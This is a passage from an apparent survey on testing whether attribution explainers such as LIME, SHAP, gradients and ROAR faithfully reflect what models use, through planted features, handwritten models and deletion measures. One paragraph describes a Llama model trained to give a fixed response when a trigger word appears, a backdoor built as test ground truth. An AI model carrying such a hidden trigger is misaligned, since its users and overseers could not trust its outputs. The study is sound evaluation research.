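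Finally, a selection can be a claim about the data. Jethani and colleagues' X-ray experiment used the labels in the public collection, so a good selection there shows where an image contains signs of an enlarged heart. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of model as explaining the link between a text and its label rather than the output of a specific model. That aim suits a scientist who wants to learn which symptoms predict a disease. But EVAL-X, REAL-X and the attacker all work by tying selections more closely to the data, and users need to know when a model departs from the data by relying on a bad cue.

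## Tests in which the right answer is known

To test whether an explainer would expose a bad cue, we need a model that we already know relies on one. Ordinary training doesn't give us that knowledge, because it adjusts the model's weights until the predictions are good but doesn't record which features those predictions depend on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* explains that faithfulness is judged by proxies because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

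A common workaround is to assume that an accurate model works sensibly. Camburu and colleagues cite a test of explainers for models that read the start of a sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. The test's designers assumed that the model focused on the subject. An explainer that pointed to another word scored lower, even if the model had used that word.

It is safer to design the model or the data so that part of the right answer is known from the design. That answer also has to be about the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine a label in the data from those that influence a model's prediction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*.

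The feature that determines the label is easy to confuse with the feature the model uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) overlays geometric shapes on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?* and treats the shape as the correct explanation. Since the background doesn't predict the label, a well-trained model has no reason to use it, but it still might. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained two types of network on pictures of this sort. Three explainers put about 95% of their weight inside the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. Either the explainers were wrong about the transformer or it did use the background. Lee and colleagues suspect it did, but the data aren't enough to tell.

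### Beer reviews with words the model could not use

The test in *Can I Trust the Explainer?* gets its answers from a model that selects words first and predicts second. Camburu and colleagues trained three copies of it on about 100,000 beer reviews to predict the ratings for appearance, aroma and mouthfeel, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then prepared the test as follows:

1. Run the model on a review and note which words the selector keeps. The predictor receives only those words.
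2. Discard the review if it fails the re-selection check for encoding. If it passes, count every unselected word as irrelevant.
3. Delete each selected word in turn and run the predictor again. If the score moves by 0.1 or more, count the word as clearly relevant.
4. Discard the review if it has no clearly relevant word.
5. Have an explainer rank all the words in the review by importance.

In symbols, with *S* for the selected words and *p* for the predictor, a word *s* is clearly relevant if

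$$|\,p(S\setminus\{s\})-p(S)\,|\ge 0.1$$

The threshold of one step on the rating scale is strict. Usually only one or two words in a review met it, although the selector kept an average of 17 words for appearance, 11 for aroma and 9 for mouthfeel. The other selected words may matter in combination, or the selector may have kept them only to avoid breaking up a phrase. Because it is unclear which, the test doesn't score how the explainer ranks these words against each other. It counts an error only when the explainer ranks an irrelevant word first or above a clearly relevant one.

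| Rating | Explainer | Irrelevant word ranked first | Any irrelevant word above a clearly relevant one | Average number of such irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | LIME | 4.24% | 24.39% | 7.02 |
| | SHAP | 4.74% | 16.81% | 1.16 |
| | L2X | 6.58% | 28.85% | 3.54 |
| Aroma | LIME | 14.79% | 32.08% | 12.74 |
| | SHAP | 4.24% | 13.53% | 0.83 |
| | L2X | 12.95% | 31.61% | 4.41 |
| Mouthfeel | LIME | 2.92% | 13.93% | 3.48 |
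| | SHAP | 2.65% | 9.20% | 9.25 |
| | L2X | 12.77% | 29.83% | 3.70 |

Most words in a review are irrelevant, so a random ranking would usually put an irrelevant word first. All three explainers did far better than that. But for about one aroma review in seven, the word that LIME ranked as most important had no effect on the prediction.

(One entry looks like a mistake. If SHAP misranked words in only 9.20% of mouthfeel reviews and the average over all reviews was 9.25 words, the standard deviation would have to be at least 29. The paper gives 9.70, so at least one of the three figures is wrong.)

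L2X did worse than SHAP on eight of the nine measures, even though the test is about feature selection, and L2X selects features while SHAP weighs them. Camburu and colleagues blame the setting for how many words matter, which L2X requires in advance. They used the average number that people had highlighted, which was 23 for appearance, 18 for aroma and 13 for mouthfeel. These are all higher than the model's own averages, and in practice a user wouldn't know the right number either.

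In one mouthfeel review, for example, the only clearly relevant word by the 0.1 rule was "gorgeous". L2X's top 13 words did not include it, but did include "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" (the foam that clings to the glass). LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, although the model had not passed "mouthfeel" to its predictor. Anyone judging by plausibility would still prefer L2X's list, because "mouthfeel" is an obvious basis for a mouthfeel rating and "gorgeous" is an odd one.

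The high weight that LIME and SHAP give "lacing" is partly defensible, because their weights also describe copies of the review with some words removed, and the selector may keep "lacing" in some of those copies. The weight is still an error if the user wants to know what produced this particular rating.

Camburu and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. If a review contains only one clearly relevant word, an explainer could rank that word first, rank everything else badly and still get a perfect score. All three models also have the same architecture. The test can't be run on a typical model, which reads every word, so we can't declare any of them irrelevant beforehand.

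The filtering leaves an unusual set of reviews. The encoding check removed 72.0% of the aroma reviews, and the requirement for a clearly relevant word removed 58.0% of the rest, leaving about 12%. For appearance and mouthfeel, about 23% and 20% remained. A review with one decisive word should be easier to explain than one in which ten words each matter a little, so the error rates may be lower than they would be on the full set of reviews. However, the encoding check doesn't quite prove that unselected words had no influence, so some of the counted errors may not be errors.

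### Explanations that survive the destruction of the model

We can also test an explainer while knowing almost nothing about the model. If an explanation describes what a network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after.

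Plain gradients measure how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The gradient maps changed when the network's weights changed, as did the maps from GradCAM, a coarser method. Guided backpropagation also works backwards from the score but drops negative signals on the way. It produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the network was random, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM.

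The researchers also shuffled the labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images. These networks must have memorised the labels, because there was no pattern to learn. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as if the shape had determined the answer. The method's maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. This fits Rudin's observation that saliency maps tend to highlight edges.

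The integrated gradients method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still looked like the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers were random. The sign of each value shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. These signs lost their correlation with the originals almost at once, but someone looking only at the map's brightness would have missed the change.

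Passing this test is very weak evidence that an explainer is faithful. An explainer that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator would pass, since new weights would give a new picture. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the images, so failing may be less serious than it seems. When the task was to recognise one of several objects in a picture, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed a modified version of the test.

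A similar idea works for text. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses a setting in which the model should have learned no link between the labels and any particular words or positions. If an explainer keeps favouring some of them, the preference probably comes from the explainer.

### Planting a feature in the training data

An experimenter can add a conspicuous feature to the training data, such as a watermark on every image from one class, and check whether explainers find it. But a model may ignore the watermark if the rest of the image is enough to identify the class. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A model trained on it did well when shown either the background or the animal alone. The earlier researchers had declared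 the background to be the correct explanation, but they couldn't know whether the model relied on it.

Zhou and colleagues forced the issue by spoiling the original features. Before adding the watermark, they kept each image's label with probability *r* and flipped it otherwise. With two classes, a model that ignores the watermark can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

At *r* = 0.5 each label is equally likely to be either class, whatever the image shows, so the image itself doesn't help predict the label. If a model gets 95% of 200 test images right, it must be using the watermark, because the probability of getting that many right by guessing is below 1 in 10<sup>43</sup>.

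They trained 100 models to tell similar bird species apart, using watermarks, blurring, changes of colour and other alterations, and examined the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct map would put nearly all its weight on the altered region. That region covered 40% of the image on average, so a map with its weight spread evenly would score 40%. SHAP, the best of the five methods, scored 69%. The methods also found a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction. (Zhou and colleagues counted the empty corner as a correct answer in that case, which earlier tests often failed to do.)

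The same method works on text. In beer reviews with random labels, researchers changed every article to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The model was right more than 97% of the time, so it had to be using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the model's attention weights, hardly more than random attention would have given them. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

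Models that select words and then predict did much better, picking out the articles almost perfectly in nearly every setting. Zhou and colleagues then made the task harder by letting the articles in only one half of the review depend on the label, so that those in the other half were decoys. The selectors still chose articles almost exclusively, but one of the two models often included decoys and missed articles that mattered. Its predictor received the decoys, so the selection was faithful by the usual standard for such models, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the decoys had influenced the prediction.

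In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted invented words in ordinary reviews. In the simplest version, one word meant "positive" and another "negative". In a second version, these words determined the label only if a third invented word was also present. In a third, the label depended on the order of two words. Models trained with these shortcuts correctly classified at least 99.7% of the test reviews containing them, while models trained without the shortcuts got 50% right, so nothing else in those reviews could have indicated the label.

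The table shows results on long film reviews for two models, an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text word by word) and BERT (an early transformer). Each figure is the share of the explainer's top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut, counting the top word for the one-word shortcut and the top two for the others.

| Model | Explainer | One word | Word plus context word | Ordered pair |
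|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Each word enters these models as a list of numbers, so its gradient is also a list, which researchers have to reduce to one score. The table uses the length of the gradient. When Bastings and colleagues averaged its components instead, precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all their datasets. Both versions are called gradient explanations, so readers who know only that a researcher "used gradients" can't tell which result to expect.

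### Models written by hand

Experimenters who write the model themselves know what it uses. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tests the weights that explainers assign to features, rather than which features they select. Its models are sums of separate terms, so each term's contribution is known exactly. They include 2,000 generated formulas and models of the same additive form trained on real data.

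Interactions need some care. Suppose the model is

$$F(x)=x_1+x_2x_3$$

and the input is (2, 3, 4). The contributions are 2 and 12, but an explainer returns three weights. Carmichael and Scheirer add the weights for the second and third features and compare the total with 12. Weights of 7 and 5 are therefore as good as 12 and 0, since the formula itself doesn't say how the two features should share the credit.

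The error measure was cosine distance, which is 0 when the contributions have the right proportions and 1 when they bear no relation to the right ones. On models of housing prices, COMPAS data and FICO credit data, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. SHAP's low error is expected, because when features don't interact, each one adds the same amount whichever features came before it, and the Shapley average returns that amount. On the generated formulas, all the explainers got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. LIME failed to run on many of the harder formulas, which is the only reason it appeared to improve with more features.

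High fidelity did not guarantee correct weights here either. Carmichael and Scheirer ranked the explainers by how accurately their weights added up to the model's output and by how correct the weights were. The correlation between the two rankings was perfect for one model and only 0.20 for another.

The 2025 benchmark from Lee and colleagues consists of small networks that each perform one operation, similar to unit tests for single functions in software. In one network, a feature value of zero is meaningful, as it is for heart rate. Multiplying the gradient by the input always gives this feature a weight of zero, and that method had an error of 11.9, while SHAP and integrated gradients had no measurable error. Another network revealed a bug in a popular software library. DeepLIFT should have been perfect on this network but had an error of 62.9, which Lee and colleagues traced to a step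 that the library applied in the wrong place. Correcting the step reduced the error to 0. Without a known answer, users would probably have blamed the model or the method.

Nobody can write a language model by hand, so for text Lee and colleagues trained a Llama model with a billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They made a second version that gave this response more reliably but was worse at other tasks. An explanation scores 1 if it puts all its weight on the trigger word.

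| Explainer | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one feature at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Deleting one feature at a time was bound to do well, because the model was trained to behave differently when the trigger is missing. The two Shapley methods estimate the same quantity, so the gap between 0.669 and 0.135 must come mostly from the estimation (sampling ran on 100 prompts and KernelSHAP on 1,000). The low scores for the first version could mean either that the explainers did badly or that the trigger controlled the response less than the model's trainers intended.

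Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get their answers by intervention. They build simple synthetic images, tables and time series out of separable parts, remove one part, and take the drop in the model's score as that part's true importance:

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

Here *S<sub>j</sub>* is the part removed. They can remove the wings from an artificial picture of a bird without leaving a hole, so the model still receives a normal-looking image. They report significant limitations in the nine explainers they tested. But the formula assumes a particular definition of importance. If either of two parts is enough for the prediction, both get a true importance of 0, and an explainer that named one of them as sufficient would score lower.

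### From planted features to ordinary behaviour

*AttributionLab* (2023), another synthetic benchmark, concedes that its settings "may appear primitive" beside real data, but defends them as a controlled laboratory for testing explainers before they are used. This defence is most convincing when an explainer fails the test. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that can't handle a simple sum shouldn't be trusted with a neural network full of interactions.

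Methods that fail on a handwritten network don't always fail on a trained one. Lee and colleagues compared their handwritten networks with networks trained on the same data. In a task where some features cancelled the effect of others, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handwritten network but only about 0.06 on the trained ones. Cancellation pushed the gradients to zero in the handwritten network, and Lee and colleagues speculate that this doesn't happen in trained networks because the computation is spread over many neurons. In a task with abrupt changes in the gradient, however, integrated gradients had a higher error on the trained networks (17.9) than on the handwritten one (1.9).

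Success in one test carries over to other tests even less reliably. Gradient times input scored perfectly on the LSTM with one planted word, but its score fell to 0.35 when the shortcut required a second word and to 0.59 when BERT replaced the LSTM. Real shortcuts often need several words. Bastings and colleagues mention film-review models that learned to read ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means nothing by itself.

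There is also a reason in principle why the evidence runs out. Planted features give a definite answer because the experimenter has made everything else useless. Zhou and colleagues calculated what happens when the original features become useful again. For a nearly perfect model, the planted feature's Shapley share of the credit must be at least

$$1.5-r$$

The share must be 100% at *r* = 0.5, but it can be anywhere from 70% to 100% at *r* = 0.8, and from 50% to 100% at *r* = 1, when the original labels are intact. Most real datasets resemble the last case, with many features that could each support the prediction, so the experimenter does not know which ones the model uses.

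Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers plant a feature of the kind they fear, train a copy of the model that has to use it, and check whether their explainer finds it. A hospital worried about scanner labels could run this test by planting scanner labels in its own images. This would give it evidence about its own architecture and images, which is much more useful than a published score on film reviews. However, the hospital can only test for cues it has already thought of.

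Some of the researchers behind the 2018 test with random weights later studied whether explanations reveal a spurious cue that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and dog photographs. They checked whether each model relied on the cue by adding it to other images and counting how often the prediction switched. They classed a model as relying on the cue if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

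When an image contained the tag, the saliency maps usually highlighted it, even for models that ignored it, so a developer couldn't tell from a highlighted tag which kind of model she had. The correct map for a model that relied on the tag would show only the tag. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to that map when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. None of the mapping methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explainers may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

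Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions. It was 3 among people who saw saliency maps, whether or not they had been warned about possible planted signals, so the maps made people hesitate but did not lead them to reject the models. The only group that rejected them, with a median of 2, had been warned and was using a method that measures a model's response to a concept the user has named in advance.

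## Tests that remove or keep the selected features

Planted features and handwritten models give definite answers, but only about models built for the test. With an ordinary model, researchers usually delete the selected features from the input, or delete everything else, and see what happens to the output. They only need to be able to query the model, and don't have to know beforehand which features it uses.

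### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual scores for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Write *f(x)* for the score that the model gives its predicted class on the text *x*, and *R* for the selected words. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus R)$$

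Sufficiency is how much the score falls when only the selected words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when those words are removed, so higher is better.

The toy sentiment program gave "The movie was good, it was actually nice" a score of 0.7 because it found "nice" and stopped there.

| Selection | Score with only these words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
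|---|---|---|---|---|
| {nice} | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| {good} | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| {good, nice} | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The pair ties with {nice} on sufficiency and easily beats it on comprehensiveness, even though the program based its original score on "nice" alone. Deleting "nice" makes the program run a check that it skipped the first time, and comprehensiveness reflects the result of that second run. The pair correctly identifies which words would have to be deleted for the review to lose its favourable score, but not which words the program used to produce that score.

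Deleting *R* leaves all the other words, so the comprehensiveness of *R* equals the sufficiency score of those words. When a text contains the same evidence twice, an explanation that includes only one copy will therefore have low comprehensiveness, even if the model used only one copy.

Neither score penalises length. Selecting the whole review gives a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.7, which is as good as the pair. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the length in advance. If an explainer weighs every word, they keep its top *k* words, where *k* is the average number that people marked in that dataset. A fact about the annotators thus decides how much of the explanation gets tested. As an alternative, they average over several lengths:

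$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\bigl[f(x)-f(x\setminus R_k)\bigr]$$

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is empty, and the other *R<sub>k</sub>* are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Sufficiency is averaged in the same way.

These are the averages for a BERT-based model of film reviews. The first column of figures measures how well each explainer's ranking recovers the words people marked.

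| Explainer | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched people's choices best, while LIME matched them hardly better than a random order did. Yet LIME had the best value on both removal scores, here and on five of the other six datasets, so these scores clearly measure something other than plausibility. It is harder to say whether LIME is more faithful, because it gets its weights by deleting words and fitting the model's responses, and the scores are also based on how the model responds when words are deleted.

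DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question" and said their leaderboard was better viewed as a "results board".

### Two possible causes of a lower score

A review with half its words missing is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the model's training data. If the score falls, the model may have lost its evidence, or it may simply handle mangled text badly. (The toy program is immune because it can search any string for a phrase.)

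Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. A standard image network correctly classified 76.68% of unaltered photographs from the ImageNet collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

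Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points that the original network lost, so the damaged photographs evidently still contained most of what a network needs. The pixels were chosen at random, so no explainer was responsible for the drop. But if an explainer had picked the same pixels, a test without retraining would have shown the same large drop and made the explainer look excellent.

Comparing each explainer with a random ordering of the features only partly corrects for this, because different selections damage the picture in different ways. One explainer may scatter grey dots over the picture and another may cut out a solid block, and the network may not have been trained on pictures with either kind of damage.

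The result also depends on what replaces the missing features. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, use two common measures for images. The deletion curve shows how the model's score changes as pixels are removed, starting with those supposed to be most important. The insertion curve shows how the score changes as pixels are added in the same order to a blank or otherwise uninformative picture. Akter et al. warn that changing the starting picture, replacement value, division into regions or order can change the outcome, and they treat the measures as "complementary evidence" about what the model relies on.

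Deleting a word from a text can mislead even when the remaining text is normal. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves "the film was good", which any sentiment model can process. The score will change a great deal, but the deletion has added evidence for a positive verdict as well as removing evidence for a negative one.

A test can also be unfair if it removes more text for some explainers than for others. Some newer tests hide each word to a degree that depends on the weight an explainer gives it, so the total amount hidden depends on how the explainer spreads its weights. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that these differences may unfairly penalise some explainers, and corrects the scores for the information each explainer is expected to lose.

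An explanation method can also optimize the score directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches for the ranking of features with the best insertion and deletion curves. A high score then shows mainly that the search worked, at least for the kind of replacement it used. The paper sensibly evaluates its rankings with two kinds of replacement and measures how much the choice alters the scores. Changing the model can also raise scores. Hsia and colleagues greatly improved a model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing its predictions or its explanations on ordinary inputs.

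### Retraining on the damaged inputs

Hooker and colleagues turned their remedy into a test called ROAR, short for remove and retrain:

1. Run the explainer on every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each damaged training set.
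4. Measure their accuracy on the test images damaged in the same way. The faster it falls as more pixels go, the better the explainer.

This takes a lot of computation. The study needed 540 modified datasets, counting training and test sets separately. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation identified informative pixels no better than a random order did. Two methods that combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image did much better. One averages the squared values, and the other takes the variance of the original values. Averaging the maps without squaring did worse than using a single map.

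One objection to ROAR is that it evaluates an explanation of one network by training others. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. But a pixel can be informative without the original network having used it. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes an explanation method for images and evaluates it partly with ROAR, says that deletion without retraining measures a particular model, while ROAR is more an indicator of whether an explainer finds the key features of the dataset.

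Suppose a network diagnoses X-rays from a hospital tag and ignores the lungs. A faithful explanation would select the tag. ROAR blanks out the tag on every image and trains new networks, which learn to use the lungs and do just as well. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the faithful explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues anticipated this kind of redundancy and recommend removing more and more pixels, so that accuracy drops sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. That drop shows when the images no longer contain the information needed for a diagnosis, but it can't show which evidence the first network used.

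The same difficulty affects the artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to defend retraining. Each case has 16 features that share a source of noise, and only the first four carry any information about the label. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if those 12 mattered, but with retraining it held steady until only the four informative features were left. They took this as proof that retraining gives the right result.

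For the original model, the first verdict is more defensible than they allow. A smaller version shows why. Let

$$x_1=\text{signal}+\text{noise},\qquad x_2=\text{noise}$$

The best linear model computes *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. The second feature contains no information about the signal by itself, but the model uses it to cancel noise, so replacing it with its average puts the noise back into the prediction. A model fitted to the 16 features will usually use the 12 uninformative ones in a similar way. Retraining hides this dependence because the four informative features also share the noise, and a new model can cancel it among them. ROAR correctly shows that the other 12 features aren't needed for prediction, but the first model did depend on them.

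Retrained networks can also learn to use the shape of the removed region as a clue. If an explainer marks exactly the pixels of a dog, removing them leaves a dog-shaped grey hole, and a network trained on thousands of such pictures can learn to recognise the hole. This is another form of the encoding problem, and it is why Jethani and colleagues distrust tests that retrain. It makes good explainers score worse, because accuracy stays high after the right pixels are removed. An explainer that marks a vague blob leaves an outline that reveals less about the object, which may be one reason for the persistent "blurriness bias" that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD.

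### Training the model to expect missing words

If deleting words confuses a model only because it never saw deletions in training, developers can include them in training. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, the language model with a layer of labelled concepts. During training, they hid each word with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1, and the model learned to restore the hidden words. Tests delete a word by replacing it with the same marker that hid words in training, so a text with a few deletions is familiar to the model. An earlier paper from 2024, also led by Madsen, used the idea when fine-tuning existing models.

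Madsen and colleagues build this into a definition of faithfulness. They first fix a set of permitted changes to the input or to the model's internal state, and a tolerance ξ. An explanation is then faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: for every permitted change, the effect that the explanation predicts is within ξ of the effect that actually occurs, or |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- Validity: the model's training covered changes of this kind.

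On this definition, ordinary deletion fails validity. Gradients can fail agreement, because the slope at one point may not predict what happens when a word is removed. The definition is useful because it separates these two problems, which a single low score would not distinguish. Under it, anyone who calls an explanation faithful must also say which changes the claim covers.

The same explanation can be exactly faithful for one set of permitted changes and far off for a slightly larger one. For input words, Madsen and colleagues define a word's weight as the fall in the model's score when that word alone is hidden. The weights therefore match the effect of hiding any single word by definition. In the first toy review, "good" gets 0 and "nice" gets 0.1. If the permitted changes also include hiding both words, the weights add up to a predicted fall of 0.1, but the actual fall is 0.7.

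Validity also has limits. Training hides words at random, whereas a test of an explanation hides the words that matter most. Random hiding rarely removes all the praise from a review and nothing else, so the test inputs may still be unusual, though much less so than for an ordinary model. EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random subsets of features, has a similar weakness. A model that has learned to fill gaps may also predict the hidden word. For example, it can infer that the missing word in "The film was ▢ and I can't wait to see it again" was favourable. Its prediction will then barely change, even if the model relied on that word when it was visible.

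Finally, only people who train models can use this remedy. An auditor with a finished black box could fine-tune a copy on masked text, but would then be testing the copy instead of the original model. Madsen and colleagues also say that fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees than training with masks from the start.

### Infidelity, and three measures with three winners

Agreement puts a limit on each error. A measure called infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, averages the squared errors instead. For deletions it works out as

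$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i\in D}w_i-[f(x)-f(x\setminus D)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *D* is a randomly drawn set of deleted features and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of feature *i*. Lower values are better. The original definition allows other changes to the input, such as adding noise, and the user specifies how likely each change is.

That freedom can determine the result. In the toy review, for example, one set of weights comes from deleting one word at a time (0 for "good", 0.1 for "nice"), and another consists of the Shapley weights (0.3 and 0.4).

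| Deletions drawn | One-at-a-time weights | Shapley weights |
|---|---|---|
| "good" or "nice", equally likely | 0 | 0.09 |
| Always both words | 0.36 | 0 |
| Any of these three, equally likely | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The same measure can rank two explanations in opposite orders, depending on a setting that a paper may mention only in an appendix.

Shanklin and colleagues prove a similar result for different measures. They construct a model with four features, each on or off, and an input with all four on, which scores 20. Switching off features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points, respectively. The score is 1 with only features 1 and 2 on, and 6 with only features 3 and 4 on. They compare three explanations using three measures. Infidelity evaluates the weights using single deletions, while the other two measures consider only the two features with the largest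 weights.

| Weights | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation wins once. For every pair of measures, there are two explanations that they rank in opposite orders.

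The reversals happen because the features interact, as "good" and "nice" did. Features 3 and 4 look unimportant individually, since removing feature 3 lowers the score by 2 points and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1. Removing both lowers it by 19, because features 1 and 2 are almost useless without them. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversals don't come from features that help in some combinations and hurt in others.

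The proof shows that reversals can happen, so the three measures are not interchangeable, but it does not establish how often reversals happen with real models.

### One incomplete requirement, rival concepts or noisy measures

Shanklin and colleagues sort eight published measures into three families, according to what each requires of a good explanation:

| Family | Requirement | Measures |
|---|---|---|
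| Correspondence | The weights predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity; faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the named features changes the score | Comprehensiveness; area over the perturbation curve; prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | The named features keep the score high, or disturbing the others leaves it alone | Sufficiency; insertion curve; prediction gap on unimportant features |

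In one general framework, a measure combines three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to turn the comparisons into one number. ROAR falls outside this framework because it retrains the model as well as altering the input.

Measures within a family can still differ. Faithfulness correlation depends only on whether larger weights go with larger changes, so multiplying every weight by 100 leaves it unchanged but would greatly increase infidelity. A fall in the score raises comprehensiveness and a rise lowers it, whereas either one raises the prediction gap on important features. If an explanation of a favourable verdict includes "horrible", and deleting that word raises the score, the explanation does worse on comprehensiveness and better on the prediction gap.

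Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for why there are so many measures. Researchers may hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. They may share one concept and measure it with different amounts of error. Or they may share a requirement that is too incomplete to settle how to measure it. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third explanation. They argue that all eight measures share an underlying standard because each checks a claim about the model against the model's outputs. The measures differ in which claim they check. Lists of weights are as ambiguous as lists of words, because a reader can take the weights as predictions of how the score will change or merely as a ranking.

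I think the noise theory fails for examples like the one with four features. Every score there is exact and the three measures still disagree, so more data or a better estimate would change nothing. But some disagreement surely is measurement error. When a photograph with grey dots confuses a network, the resulting fall in accuracy distorts the measurement on any account of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value can be either part of what the explanation claims (for example, when it compares this applicant with an approved one) or just a technical approximation to absence.

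Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival concepts is weaker. They admit a measure to the framework only if it judges explanations by the model's outputs, so all the measures in it share that standard. They mention an alternative, on which an explanation is faithful when the model's internal computation runs through it. The two standards would give different results for the two toy programs that return identical scores by different steps, whichever altered inputs were used. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to output-based measures of weights and selections, and it holds up well for those.

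Some of the confusion is simply verbal. According to Subhash and colleagues, what one paper calls robustness another may call stability or even fidelity.

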